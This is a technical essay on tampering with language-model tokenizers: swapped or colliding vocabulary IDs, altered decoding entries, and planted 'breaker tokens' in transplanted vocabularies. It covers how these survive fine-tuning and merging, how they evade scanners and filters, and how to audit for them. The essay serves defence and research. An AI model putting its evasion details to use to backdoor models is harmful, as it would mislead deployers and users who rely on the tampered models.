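| Weights | Usually training, and knowledge of the model | Some look for hidden behaviour, and any comparison of digests reveals a change | Anything from a few numbers to several gigabytes |
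| Code in the repository | A short script | Most model scanners look for malicious code | Often a few dozen readable lines |

Altering a tokenizer's vocabulary takes much less effort than altering a model's weights. Training a hidden behaviour into the weights takes data and computing power, and the result may be unreliable. However, weights can respond to context in ways that a vocabulary entry cannot, so an attacker with enough resources might still prefer to alter them. A malicious script takes no more skill than an altered vocabulary, and it works as soon as the user runs it.

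An altered tokenizer has a clearer advantage in evading security scanners. Divyanshu argues that security checks concentrate on malicious code, leaked secrets and altered weights or computational graphs. The database used in Nguyen and colleagues' study supports this. It belongs to Protect AI, a security company that had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, and it sorts threats into three classes: code that runs when a model loads, hidden changes to the model's architecture, and unsafe operations while the model runs. An edited vocabulary entry doesn't fit any of them. Hugging Face labels the tokenizer file in *phi-4-heretic* "Safe". There is no reason to suspect the file, but the label doesn't establish that its vocabulary matches Microsoft's.

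Still, avoiding a scanner helps an attacker less if users ignore its warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models in 5,040 public code repositories, although developers use some of these models only for testing. They then examined 554 places where programs load a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported fault. In 553 of them, the program had no safeguard or had switched it off. A separate check found 48 places where the program explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run. The sample includes only projects that already use flagged models, so it can't represent developers in general. But an attacker targeting users like these doesn't need an altered tokenizer.

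Someone who downloads the original and altered tokenizer files and compares them will find a one-line edit within seconds. Without that comparison, the edit is easy to miss in a file of several megabytes. Hugging Face's website does not display the *phi-4-heretic* tokenizer because it is too large.

The objection therefore holds when users run code from the repository or load files in formats that can contain code, or when the attacker can already run programs on the machine. In these cases, protecting the tokenizer alone achieves little. The objection is weaker for a company that accepts only SafeTensors files, refuses to run repository code and compares the digests of the weights with the developer's, because an altered tokenizer may be the only change that still gets through.

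It is also weaker for derivative models. Someone who quantizes a model writes new weight files and may leave out the original's scripts, but normally keeps the vocabulary. An attacker who wants a change to reach derivative models therefore has more reason to put it in the tokenizer than in a script.

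## Working out whether fine-tuning removes the change

Holmes states that "tampering survives fine-tuning", and Divyanshu argues the same from the fact that fine-tuning doesn't regenerate the vocabulary. Neither reports an experiment. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues altered the tokenizers of finished models but never trained those models afterwards. Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that measures how much of the attack remains after fine-tuning a model with an altered vocabulary entry.

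After fine-tuning, the derivative's tokenizer file usually still contains the altered entry. Whether the entry still does the same harm depends on whether anyone trained the model with the altered file, and on what text they used. For now, the harm can only be judged from how training works, so most conclusions about it are inferences.

### How the file gets into a fine-tune

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documents a fine-tuning program that loads the base model's tokenizer if the developer doesn't supply one. The program's upload function publishes that tokenizer with the new weights, so a developer can pass on an altered file without opening it. Supplying a clean tokenizer replaces the altered file and ends the attack, because the base model's weights still match the original mapping.

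The program can also update the tokenizer's special tokens, which would change the file's digest but leave the altered entry in place. It accepts training data already converted to token IDs. If the data was converted with a clean tokenizer, the model trains on correct IDs and learns nothing about the altered mapping. The altered file may still be distributed with the finished model, exposing its users to the full attack.

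### Copies that involve no training

Quantization and format conversion usually give the model no chance to adapt, so an altered entry passes on with its full effect.

NVIDIA's collision, which gives "deny" and "allow" the same ID, is probably an exception, because GGUF's vocabulary list holds only one string per ID. The converter has to drop one word or stop with an error. If it drops "deny", the tokenizer will build that word from fragments, and the model will probably still understand it. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance across 20 benchmarks when the text was split into pieces at random. If the converter drops "allow", the attack on "deny" remains. A swap fits into the list and passes through conversion unchanged.

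When two models are merged, the altered entry survives only if the merged model keeps the tokenizer file that contains it. If neither parent trained with the altered file, keeping the clean file removes the attack. But if one parent has learned a swap, its row 9772 means "allow" while the other parent's means "deny", and neither tokenizer file matches the average of the two rows.

### The rows for "deny" and "allow"

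A full fine-tune with the altered file is harder to judge, because the model can learn from the wrong IDs. At each position in the training text, the model gives every token ID *t* a probability *p<sub>t</sub>*, and *y* is the ID that actually comes next. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, give the gradient for the output row *W<sub>t</sub>* as

(*p<sub>t</sub>* − 1[*t* = *y*]) *h*

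Here *h* is the model's final vector, and 1[*t* = *y*] is 1 for the correct ID and 0 for all others. Training moves each output row against its gradient, so the correct ID's row moves towards *h* and every other row moves away from *h*. An input row changes only when its ID occurs in the text.

In the original vocabulary, "deny" has token ID 9772 and "allow" has token ID 3499. The table shows what happens to the four rows if the two tables are separate.

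| Row | Collision (both words are 3499) | Swap ("deny" is 3499, "allow" is 9772) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input row 9772 | No updates, because no text produces this ID | Updates wherever the data contain "allow" |
| Input row 3499 | Updates from both words | Updates wherever the data contain "deny" |
| Output row 9772 | Only moves away from *h* | Moves towards *h* where "allow" comes next |
| Output row 3499 | Moves towards *h* where either word comes next | Moves towards *h* where "deny" comes next |

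Suppose the next word in a training sentence is "deny", and the model gives token 9772 a probability of 0.6 and token 3499 a probability of 0.05. Under either alteration, the tokenizer encodes "deny" as 3499, so 3499 is the training target. Row 9772 has the gradient 0.6*h* and moves away from *h*, while row 3499 has the gradient −0.95*h* and moves towards it. After enough such sentences, the model outputs 3499 where it used to output 9772.

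When the data consist of prompts and answers, Hugging Face's program by default trains the model only on its errors in the answers. A "deny" in a prompt can still change the input row, but the model learns to write the new ID only from answers that contain the word.

Training could in principle completely undo an attack that swaps two tokens. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) proves that renumbering tokens does no harm if the rows of both tables move with them, so a model that exchanged the two tokens' rows in both tables would work perfectly with the swapped file. Training may come close to this if both words occur often, in sentences that make their meanings clear.

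Training cannot fully undo a collision, because requests that differ only in "deny" and "allow" still produce identical IDs. The model can only learn which reading is more common. Suppose users send 100 requests with no other clue to the meaning, 70 with "deny" and 30 with "allow". Before training, the model reads all of them as "allow" and gets 70 wrong. If it learns to assume "deny", it gets the 30 "allow" requests wrong, which it previously got right.

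### How much training it takes

*To See the Unseen* (2026) gives some idea of how fast a model can learn new uses for tokens. It describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on logic problems in which 80 tokens served as symbols. Accuracy reached 90% after about 500 training steps when the symbols were English adjectives or letters, and after about 5,000 when they were tokens that Google had deliberately left unused. A short fine-tune may therefore be enough for a model to relearn familiar words such as "deny" and "allow". But the symbols presumably appeared throughout the logic problems, whereas an altered word may be rare. A word that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only about 13 times in the 12.6 million tokens that Han and colleagues used for instruction tuning.

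Many words don't occur in the fine-tuning data. In *Vocabulary-level Memory Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) counted the unused rows of BERT's embedding table in nine language tasks. On average, 47.3% of the rows were unused, ranging from 11.5% for the largest dataset to 94.3% for the smallest. For a set of film reviews, 57.9% were unused. Fine-tuning doesn't update unused input rows, so an encoding attack on a word outside the data keeps essentially its full effect.

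Rare words, which already tend to escape ordinary tests, are therefore also the ones that a later fine-tune is least likely to correct.

### What an adapter can learn

LoRA normally freezes both tables, so all four rows keep their original values. The adapter can still change how the inner layers treat ID 3499, and may compensate for the altered entry on text that resembles its training data. The closest measurement is of a different attack. In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA suppressed a malicious token in a transplanted vocabulary mainly on text that resembled the LoRA training data.

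Any compensation is in the adapter, so loading the base model alone or with a different adapter restores the original attack.

### When the edit changes the output

A decoding attack may fade during training without anyone noticing the attack existed. In Divyanshu's second demonstration, the entry for ID 3973 no longer contains the command `ls`. If the software still loads the file, the tokenizer has to encode any `ls` in the training text as smaller pieces, so ID 3973 is never the correct next token. Wherever the model would predict the command, training lowers the probability of ID 3973 and raises the probability of the pieces, which decode correctly. A full fine-tune on shell commands would probably weaken the attack.

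A fine-tune on medical conversations would do much less, because the model almost always gives `ls` a very low probability there, which makes the gradients tiny. These gradients may still add up. Han and colleagues found that Adam, a common rule for turning gradients into weight changes, takes nearly full-sized steps even for tiny gradients if they keep pointing the same way, which can move the output rows of absent tokens a long way. When the researchers trained models on Korean text, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31 to 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings. When they trained two Pythia models on English instructions, freezing the entire output table prevented less than 3%. So retraining a model for a new language might accidentally weaken a decoding attack, but an ordinary English fine-tune probably wouldn't.

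The closing bracket in Divyanshu's third demonstration is a single character, so the tokenizer can't build it from smaller pieces. It would have to skip the bracket or mark it as unknown, and the model would then train on incomplete tool calls. The model might well learn to write broken calls, which its developer should notice quickly.

Fine-tuning can't reverse an increase in token count caused by altered merge rules, because a text's token count depends only on the tokenizer. If an edit doubles the count, it stays doubled in every derivative that keeps the altered tokenizer file, even if the model learns to answer well from the unusual tokens.

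### After someone restores the clean file

Restoring the original tokenizer fully repairs a model that never trained with the altered one, but it may create a new mismatch in a model that did. The table shows the likely result for the two words.

| What the model has learned | What "deny" means to it with the clean file | What "allow" means to it with the clean file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the original mapping | Deny | Allow |
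| The collision | Mostly deny, since training left the input row alone | Something between allow and deny |
| The complete swap | Allow | Deny |

A model that has fully learned a swap would behave with the clean file as if someone had just attacked it. One that has learned half of the swap would be unreliable with either file. The swap also affects the model's output, because the model has learned to produce token ID 3499 where its training answers said "deny", and the clean file decodes 3499 as "allow". An access-control assistant could then report that it allows requests it was trained to refuse.

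Some models use the same embedding matrix for input and output. In those models, pushing output row 9772 away from *h* also changes the input embedding for "deny", so the middle row of the table would be too optimistic for them.

Mismatches like this also happen by accident. In *Failing to save OrderedVocab when using conv-bert-base*, a user named mbrunecky describes training a relative of BERT to find names in text. The scores were about 97% during training but fell to almost zero after the model was saved and reloaded. Each save had produced about a thousand warnings about gaps in the vocabulary, and mbrunecky traced the problem to a vocabulary file that listed many words more than once. Saving probably closed the gaps, which shifted the IDs of later words. That would have changed far more entries than a targeted attack does, so the collapse is an extreme case.

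For a swap, an engineer can avoid the mismatch by exchanging the two rows in both tables when restoring the file. By the same proof about renumbering, the model then behaves exactly as it did with the altered tokenizer. This preserves what the model has learned, along with any part of the attack that training hadn't removed. A collision can't be fixed this way because training used one row for both words.

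Copying the original rows back from the base model may not help much. Han and colleagues reversed less than 5% of the forgetting when they edited the changed output rows after training, but their models had forgotten much more than one word, so the result may not apply here. Further training with the clean file is probably more dependable. *TokAlign++* (2026), which adapts models to entirely new vocabularies, had the best results when the first 50 or 60% of the training changed only the embeddings and the output head.

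*The Tokens Remember* (2026) reports that after researchers edit a fact in a model or make the model unlearn it, the old answer often returns when the same text is split into different tokens. If a developer removed dangerous knowledge from a model while the tokenizer's merge rules were altered, restoring the normal rules could bring some of that knowledge back, so safety tests run before the repair need to be repeated.

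A deployer who doesn't know whether a full fine-tune used the altered file can compare input rows 9772 and 3499 with those of the base model. If the model has separate input and output tables and both rows are unchanged, the training data almost certainly contained neither ID, and restoring the clean file should be safe for these two words. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would disturb the comparison, but Hugging Face's program turns it off by default. Changed rows are weaker evidence, because training on correct IDs changes them too. The comparison is uninformative for an adapter that leaves the rows frozen. A developer who kept the training data as token IDs can check which file was used by decoding a sample with the clean tokenizer. If the altered file produced those IDs, sentences that originally contained "deny" will contain "allow" instead.

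## Checking a vocabulary borrowed from another model family

Most derivative models keep the tokenizer of the model they came from, but some developers replace it with one from a donor model in another family, which is called a tokenizer transplant. The receiving model has never learned embeddings for the donor's extra tokens, so a tool estimates them from the donor's embeddings. An attacker who publishes the donor can exploit this estimate by planting a token that the receiving model generates constantly but the donor almost never does, so testing the donor alone would not reveal it.

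### Why developers swap vocabularies

Merging and speculative decoding work best when both models use the same token IDs, and models from different companies usually don't. The *draft model* code in vLLM, a program for serving language models, checks whether the small and large models have different vocabulary sizes. Transplanting a vocabulary removes the mismatch and also helps with distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large model's probabilities for each token.

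Other developers want a vocabulary that suits their language. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes replacing the tokenizers of three Qwen3 models, which had about 151,000 tokens each, with a 49,000-token Portuguese tokenizer. This removed about 68% of the models' embedding parameters. The team had made the Portuguese tokenizer itself, but a developer who downloads one from a public repository has to trust whoever uploaded it.

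### How the tool fills in the missing rows

The usual method comes from Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, and is available in mergekit, a popular toolkit for merging models. Tokens that occur in both vocabularies keep the receiving model's own rows. For any other token *t*, the tool finds a small set *A* of shared tokens whose donor rows, multiplied by suitable weights α, add up to roughly the donor's row for *t*:

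*e<sub>t</sub>*(donor) ≈ Σ<sub>j∈A</sub> α<sub>j</sub> *e<sub>j</sub>*(donor)

It then applies the same weights to the receiving model's rows for those shared tokens:

*e<sub>t</sub>*(new) = Σ<sub>j∈A</sub> α<sub>j</sub> *e<sub>j</sub>*(receiving)

The tool picks the shared tokens one at a time, starting with the one whose row is most closely aligned with the target. It then repeatedly adds the token that best accounts for what is left and recalculates all the weights. Goddard and Fernandes Neto recommend stopping at 64 tokens. In an example with eight, they write the Portuguese word "várias" ("several") as 0.208 × "varias" + 0.161 × "varios" + 0.151 × "diversas" plus five smaller terms, one of which is −0.077 × "Brief". Odd terms like this are normal, so they don't show that someone planted a token.

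The method works because separately trained models tend to arrange their tokens in similar patterns. It needs no training and took 74 seconds to estimate about 41,000 tokens, using 32 shared tokens for each.

Transplanting a vocabulary can damage a model even when nobody has tampered with it. When Goddard and Fernandes Neto gave the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo the vocabulary of Llama 3, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell only from 64.5% to 62.2%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 55.9% to 14.6%. They attribute the larger drop to how the tokenizers split numbers. Mistral NeMo's tokenizer splits them into single digits, while Llama 3's uses groups of up to three. When they gave Mistral NeMo's vocabulary to a Qwen model that also uses single digits, its maths score fell only from 82.6% to 78.0%.

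### A token that is faint in one model and strong in the other

Real embedding rows contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the weakness. Suppose both models have the tokens A and B, and an attacker plants a token P in the donor with the weights 1 and −1.

| Model | Row for A | Row for B | Row for P (A − B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donor | (1, 0) | (1, 0.01) | (0, −0.01) |
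| Receiving model | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |

The tool correctly finds the weights 1 and −1, because no other combination of A and B gives the donor's row for P. In the donor, A and B are almost the same, so they nearly cancel. In the receiving model they point in different directions, so the same weights give P a row about 141 times as long.

Suppose both models compute the final vector *h* = (3, −2) and can choose only among these three tokens. The donor's scores are 3 for A, 2.98 for B and 0.02 for P, which gives P a probability of 2.5%. The receiving model's scores, in the same order, are 3, −2 and 5, which gives P a probability of 88%.

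### Twenty pairs of small models

The main evidence that this works in real models comes from *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by the same team that measured how LoRA affects a transplanted token. They call the planted token a breaker token. They tested each of five models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, as a donor for each of the others, giving 20 pairs. For each pair, they added one token to the donor, transplanted its vocabulary into the other model and gave both models 256 prompts from each of three sets: general instructions, questions about a passage, and maths problems. They then counted the replies that contained the token at least once.

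The table gives the receiving model's highest rate on any of the three sets.

| Receiving model | Donor: Qwen2-0.5B | Donor: Qwen3-0.6B | Donor: Gemma-2-2B | Donor: Gemma-3-1B | Donor: Ministral-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-0.5B | – | 2% | 23% | 64% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | – | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 88% | – | 1% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 31% | 70% | 100% | – | 79% |
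| Ministral-3B | 39% | 9% | 100% | 20% | – |

In ten of the 20 pairs, the token appeared in at least half of the receiving model's replies on some prompt set and in no more than 5% of the donor's on any set. Qwen2-0.5B with Gemma-3-1B's vocabulary is not among the ten because the donor produced the token in up to 8% of its replies. In four pairs, the receiving model almost never produced it.

Using each pair's highest rate across the three prompt sets makes the attack look more effective. Only six pairs reached 50% on all three. Gemma-2-2B with Qwen2's vocabulary, for example, wrote the token in 77% of its answers to maths problems but in only 14% of its replies to general instructions. Ministral-3B was also the donor in four of the ten successful pairs, and it scores 24% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so few developers would probably want to borrow from it.

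The effect comes from the token's design, not simply from adding one. In two pairs, Liu and colleagues also planted tokens with random embeddings, and the receiving model never generated them. The attack also works with larger models. In 23 pairs with a small receiving model and a donor of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the median of the highest rates was 93%. In six pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average was 54%.

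The attacker also chooses the text that the token stands for. In Liu and colleagues' examples, one receiving model filled an entire reply with the planted token, another inserted an insult into a maths answer, and a third added a short tag to an otherwise good answer about Scottish independence. A user would notice the repetition at once, but might take the tag for a formatting error.

### How much the attacker must know in advance

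The result depends on the receiving model's embeddings, so the attacker has to choose a target before publishing the donor. But one donor can carry planted rows for several targets. In one test, Liu and colleagues put five rows, each for a different receiving model, into one Gemma-2-2B donor. The donor produced none of the five tokens, but on at least one prompt set, every reply from each receiving model contained at least one of them.

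The tool estimates each new token separately, so planting more rows doesn't weaken any of them. An attacker can therefore target the most popular base models without knowing who will use the donor. But each planted row is another entry a defender could find.

A planted row sometimes works on a model it wasn't designed for. Liu and colleagues designed one for Gemma-2-2B whose token appeared in up to 76% of Ministral-3B's replies, and another whose token appeared in up to 30% of Gemma-3-1B's. The attack also worked with FOCUS, CLP and WECHSEL, three other transplant methods that reuse weights. For those tests, the researchers designed each row for the specific method, which a real attacker would have to guess.

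### Transplants that already harm the model

A developer would probably have rejected most of the ten successful models in the table anyway. In nine of them, a transplant without any planted token raised perplexity by more than half. For Qwen3-0.6B with Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary, perplexity rose from 26 to 596, and the MMLU score fell from 41% to 26%. Adding the planted token barely changed these figures.

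Liu and colleagues respond to this objection with six pairs in which the clean transplant left the model usable, raising perplexity by no more than 25% and lowering accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The planted token still appeared in 91 to 100% of the model's replies on at least one prompt set, and in less than 5% of the donor's replies.

But none of the six pairs combines models from different companies. Two are Llama pairs, two are Qwen pairs, one is a Gemma pair and one is Mistral with Ministral. In five of the six, the clean transplant changed perplexity by 0.3% or less, most likely because the vocabularies were already nearly identical. A developer would seldom need a transplant between such models. The sixth pair, Gemma-3-1B with Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary, is more realistic, but the planted token raised perplexity from 35 to 50, which a careful developer could notice.

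So the evidence is weakest for the transplants developers have most reason to make. Those transplants can still produce usable models, as Mistral NeMo's MMLU score shows, and a developer may accept some initial damage and repair it with more training. Goddard and Fernandes Neto gave a small Llama model Qwen's vocabulary and then trained it on two billion tokens of English text, after which it recovered most of the text-prediction performance it had lost.

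### Training or merging the model afterwards

LoRA training removed the planted token from only some kinds of replies. Liu and colleagues started with Qwen2-0.5B using Ministral-3B's vocabulary. This model wrote the token in at least 98% of its replies on all three prompt sets. They trained three separate adapters for it, each on 5,000 examples, and tested each adapter on ten kinds of text. The table gives the share of replies that still contained the token for four of those kinds of text.

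| Adapter's training data | General instructions | Maths problems | Medical flashcards | Continuing Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General instructions | 3% | 70% | 2% | 99% |
| Programming tasks | 6% | 55% | 7% | 96% |
| Maths problems | 64% | 0% | 79% | 96% |

A developer who trained on maths problems and tested on similar ones would conclude that the model was clean. A larger adapter helped somewhat. With four times the usual rank, training on general instructions reduced the rate on maths problems from 70% to 23%, but the rate on Wikipedia text fell only to 88%.

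The results for Qwen3-0.6B, also with Ministral-3B's vocabulary, were better. Training on general instructions reduced the share of continuations containing the token to 14% or less on most kinds of text, including maths problems, but the share for Wikipedia text was still 87%. The benefit therefore spreads further in some models than in others.

The adapters left the planted row frozen, so they could lower the token's score only by changing the final vector *h*. In a separate test, a short LoRA run brought the rate close to zero, but the token reappeared when Liu and colleagues multiplied the planted row by 1.2. Normal use would not enlarge the row like this, but the test confirms that the row was still there.

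Full fine-tuning might work much better, though nobody seems to have tested it. It would also update the planted row, and because the planted token is never the correct answer, training should quickly lower the probability of one that appears in nearly every reply. The researchers say in a web summary of the work, also titled *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, that they did not evaluate heavy retraining and don't claim the attack survives it.

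Liu and colleagues merged two affected models with clean relatives, using three common methods, and the planted token still appeared in at least 99.6% of replies. The clean relative has no row for that token, so the merged model gets an exact copy of the affected model's row. Averaging the other weights didn't change *h* enough to suppress the token.

### Statistical filters

A filter that looks for unusual embeddings in the donor is unlikely to find a planted token. Liu and colleagues tried a scanner based on *Fishing for Magikarp*, a paper on under-trained tokens. The scanner flags tokens whose embeddings are among the shortest 1% or closely resemble those of unused tokens. It flagged five of the 20 planted tokens, all because their embeddings were short. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the length rule flags about 1,500 entries, so a developer would have little reason to suspect the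 planted one.

A second filter measured how much of each embedding lies outside the donor's main directions of variation. The planted tokens scored close to the average for ordinary tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that if an attacker can freely adjust the single measurement a filter uses, the filter can't catch nearly all planted tokens without also flagging nearly all ordinary ones. The proof doesn't cover tests of the receiving model's output, where a successful attack has to be visible.

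### An audit in five steps

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's behaviour before and after the transplant. They haven't published a detection rate for this audit, and they say in their web summary that they did not fully evaluate the defences they suggest. But the reasoning behind the steps is sound, and a developer can carry them out without the donor's training data.

1. Transplant only the tokens the project needs. Each row is a separate calculation, so leaving one out doesn't affect the others. If a merge requires the whole vocabulary, the developer can give the unneeded tokens the average of the receiving model's own rows, which takes nothing from the donor. When Goddard and Fernandes Neto did this for all the new tokens in a small Llama model with Qwen's vocabulary, the MMLU score was the same as with their own method, 36.4%. For Mistral NeMo with Llama 3's vocabulary,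 it was 59.4% instead of 62.2%.

2. Quarantine the added rows. The developer should record the ID of every new row and keep the model away from users and other projects until the tests are finished. Counting the vocabulary entries isn't enough, because an attacker can reuse an entry that the donor's developer had reserved, which leaves the total unchanged.

3. Measure how often each new token appears. The prompts should cover many subjects, including ones unlike any later training data, and the developer should repeat them at several temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks tokens). Liu and colleagues also suggest nearly empty prompts, such as a single space. A healthy model usually continues with a common word, so a rare token that dominates there is suspicious. If a token appears in none of *n* replies, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, or about 1.2% for 256 replies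 and 0.1% for 3,000.

4. Compare the results with a clean transplant. A new token's rate before the transplant is always zero, so an increase alone means little. A Portuguese word should become common in Portuguese replies. Repeating the transplant with a trusted copy of the donor and the same settings shows which increases are normal. It also separates ordinary damage from an attack, as with the rise in perplexity from 35 to 50 in the Gemma pair. Without a trusted copy, a version with average rows can serve as a rougher comparison.

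5. Discard the donor if one token, or a small group, keeps turning up where it doesn't belong. Liu and colleagues advise starting again with a trusted donor or a different method. Fine-tuning the affected model until the token disappears from the tests is risky, because it may still appear on other kinds of text.

Counting replies can miss a token that appears only rarely. A more sensitive test is to run the model over ordinary text and record the probability it gives each new token at every position. Suppose that a developer rejects any token whose probability reaches *q* at a share δ or more of the positions. Liu and colleagues show that a token that passes will appear in a reply of *T* tokens with a probability of at most

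1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*T*</sup> + δ*T*

With *q* and δ both set to one in 100,000 and replies of 256 tokens, the limit is about 0.5%. Confirming such a small δ takes at least 300,000 positions, which is a modest amount of text. These strict settings will flag many harmless tokens, so the developer needs to examine each flagged token before rejecting it. The limit holds only if the test text resembles what users will send, so a developer can't rely on it after testing a customer-service model on Wikipedia articles.

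## Comparing a tokenizer with a trusted copy

An inherited tokenizer should match the original, so the most reliable way to check it is to compare it with a trusted copy. A deployer can also test the file alone, for example by encoding and decoding a sentence, but such tests miss a swap of the IDs for "deny" and "allow". After the swap, each string still has its own ID, and encoding then decoding "deny" still returns "deny". A deployer can detect the change only by checking the IDs against the originals or by observing the behaviour of a model that learned the original IDs.

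### Seven checks in order of cost

1. Compare the SHA-256 digests of the two files. This shows whether they differ, but not where.
2. Compare the parsed contents. A script reads both files as data, so spacing and the order of the vocabulary entries no longer matter, and lists every entry that somebody added, removed or changed. The order of the merge rules does matter, so the script has to preserve it.
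3. Check that strings and IDs are unique. The script should look for repeated strings in the raw file, because many JSON parsers silently keep only one of them.
4. Check the merge rules against the vocabulary. Both parts of each rule, and the piece they form, need an entry.
5. Do a round trip, which means encoding a text, decoding the IDs and comparing the result with the original. Some differences are normal. For example, bert-base-uncased returns everything in lower case.
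6. Encode fixed test sentences and compare the result with known IDs.
7. Measure the model's loss on clean text. The loss for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct ID, so wrong IDs usually raise it. This is the only check that requires running the model.

The mapping between strings and IDs must be one-to-one. NVIDIA points out that an attacker could also assign the same string to several IDs, which may hide the attack because the decoded text still matches what the user meant. A GGUF file can easily contain such a repetition because each ID is just a position in its token list.

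### What the standard loader enforces

Hugging Face's tokenizer library enforces only the merge-rule check. Its *Tokenizers documentation* describes a byte-pair vocabulary simply as a dictionary of strings and their IDs. The source code in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2* looks up both parts of every merge rule and the piece they form, and stops with an error if any of them is missing. Docs.rs also lists the loader's seven kinds of error, none of which concerns duplicate IDs. The code doesn't attempt a round trip or compare the vocabulary with a reference.

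According to the source, the loader builds a second table for decoding, with one string per ID. When "deny" and "allow" share an ID, one overwrites the other. Which word remains depends on the internal order of a hash table, so the same IDs may decode to either sentence.

A collision can spread to other words because the loader stores merge rules by ID. Suppose a vocabulary has one rule that joins "allow" and "ing" and a later one that joins "deny" and "ing". If "allow" and "deny" share an ID, both rules are stored under the same key, and the later one replaces the earlier. The model would then receive "denying" where the user wrote "allowing".

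The merge-rule check should also make some decoding attacks harder. In a byte-pair vocabulary, a piece such as `ls` normally exists because a merge rule joins its letters. If an attacker replaces the text of that entry, `ls` disappears from the vocabulary, and version 0.22.2 should reject the file unless the attacker also changes the merge rules, which would give a defender a second difference to find. Divyanshu describes each of his edits to Phi-4 as a single string replacement, so either his software loaded the file differently or the edits needed a further change to work.

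This protection has gaps. WordPiece tokenizers such as BERT's have no merge rules to check, and llama.cpp loaded MediumIQ's altered GGUF file without a warning.

### Why a swap passes

Let *v* be the original vocabulary, which gives each string *s* an ID, and let π be the swap, which exchanges two IDs. The altered tokenizer encodes *s* as π(*v*(*s*)). To decode, it undoes both steps in reverse order:

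*v*<sup>−1</sup>(π<sup>−1</sup>(π(*v*(*s*)))) = *s*

The swap cancels out, so the round trip always returns the original text. The same is true if π rearranges the entire vocabulary, so a tokenizer with every ID wrong would pass the round trip even though the model would produce nonsense. It would also pass the merge-rule check, because the rules in the file refer to pieces by their text and every piece still has an entry.

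The file's numbering may still reveal that two words were swapped. Many byte-pair tokenizers, including GPT-2's, number their pieces in the order of the merge rules, so the swapped words would be out of sequence. But the format doesn't require this order, and a vocabulary that departs from it may be sound.

The table shows which checks find four kinds of alteration and how they respond to two harmless changes. "If used" means a check works only if the test text contains an affected piece.

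| Check | Two words swapped | Two words with one ID | New text for one ID | Merge rules altered to raise the token count | Harmless: new JSON layout | Harmless: new chat markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File digest | Found | Found | Found | Found | False alarm | False alarm |
| Parsed comparison | Found | Found | Found | Found | No alarm | Lists the additions |
| Unique strings and IDs | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | No alarm | No alarm |
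| Merge rules against vocabulary | Missed | Missed | Usually found | Missed | No alarm | No alarm |
| Round trip | Missed | If used | Usually missed | Missed | No alarm | No alarm |
| Sentences with known IDs | If used | If used | If used | Found | No alarm | No alarm |
| Loss on clean text | If used, weakly | If used, weakly | If used, weakly | Probably found | No alarm | No alarm |

If two words share an ID, a round trip of encoding and decoding always fails on text that contains both, because the ID can decode to only one of them. The round trip usually passes if the text for one ID has been replaced. If this happens to the entry for `ls`, for example, the tokenizer encodes the command as two separate letters, which decode correctly, so it never uses the altered entry. A defender should therefore also decode every ID directly and compare the strings with a trusted list.

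Detecting an altered normalizer is much like detecting an altered word. Comparing the parsed files reveals the change if the script checks the normalizer section, but test sentences reveal it only if they contain text that the altered rule changes.

### Using IDs from published examples

A deployer without a complete trusted copy can still check individual entries against published examples. NVIDIA gives the correct IDs for "deny all unauthorized users" in bert-base-uncased. Divyanshu gives four for Phi-4: 60 for `]`, 1684 for `://`, 3973 for `ls`, and 4172 for `https`. A Phi-4 derivative with different IDs for these tokens needs an explanation. Correct IDs are little evidence that the rest of the vocabulary is intact, so a complete comparison is much better when a trusted copy is available.

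Counting tokens is quicker but less informative. A sudden jump in the count can reveal altered merge rules, but swapping two single-token words doesn't change it.

### Testing the model instead of the file

The model's weights are a kind of reference too, because they still reflect the IDs that the model saw in training. But average loss is a poor way to find one altered word. If the word makes up a share *f* of the tokens and each occurrence adds δ to the total loss, the average rises by

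Δ*L* = *f* × δ

Suppose the word occurs 20 times in a million tokens and each occurrence adds 10 to the loss, which is a severe error. The average loss rises by 0.0002, which raises a perplexity of 12 to 12.0024. Any small difference in the choice of test text would hide that increase.

Averaging the loss separately for each token ID works better. If "deny" normally has a loss of 4 and now has 14, it should stand out even with only 20 occurrences. Many rare words naturally have high losses, so someone has to review the list of high-loss tokens. When two tokenizers split text differently, the comparison should use loss per character instead of loss per token.

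A deployer can test a chat model's handling of important words by asking it to translate them. If the tokenizer swaps "deny" and "allow" and the deployer asks for the Spanish word for "deny", the model receives "allow" and should answer "permitir", which means "to allow". The answer contains neither swapped word, so decoding won't reverse the swap. Forms with a capital letter or a space in front need separate tests. Nobody seems to have measured how reliably this works, and it is practical only for a short list of words.

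Fully fine-tuning a model with the altered file weakens all of these behavioural tests, since the model may have adapted to the wrong token IDs. Comparing the file with the original still reveals the change.

### False alarms

Comparing digests alone produces many false alarms. Zhang and Cao matched 194 repositories to their eleven reference tokenizers. Of these, 48 (about 25%) have files with different bytes, and therefore different digests, but none of the 48 was an attack.

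A parsed comparison that allows for formatting and older field styles would clear all but two of them. Those two need a comparison after loading. The sample isn't random, so the 25% is only a rough guide to what a deployer would see.

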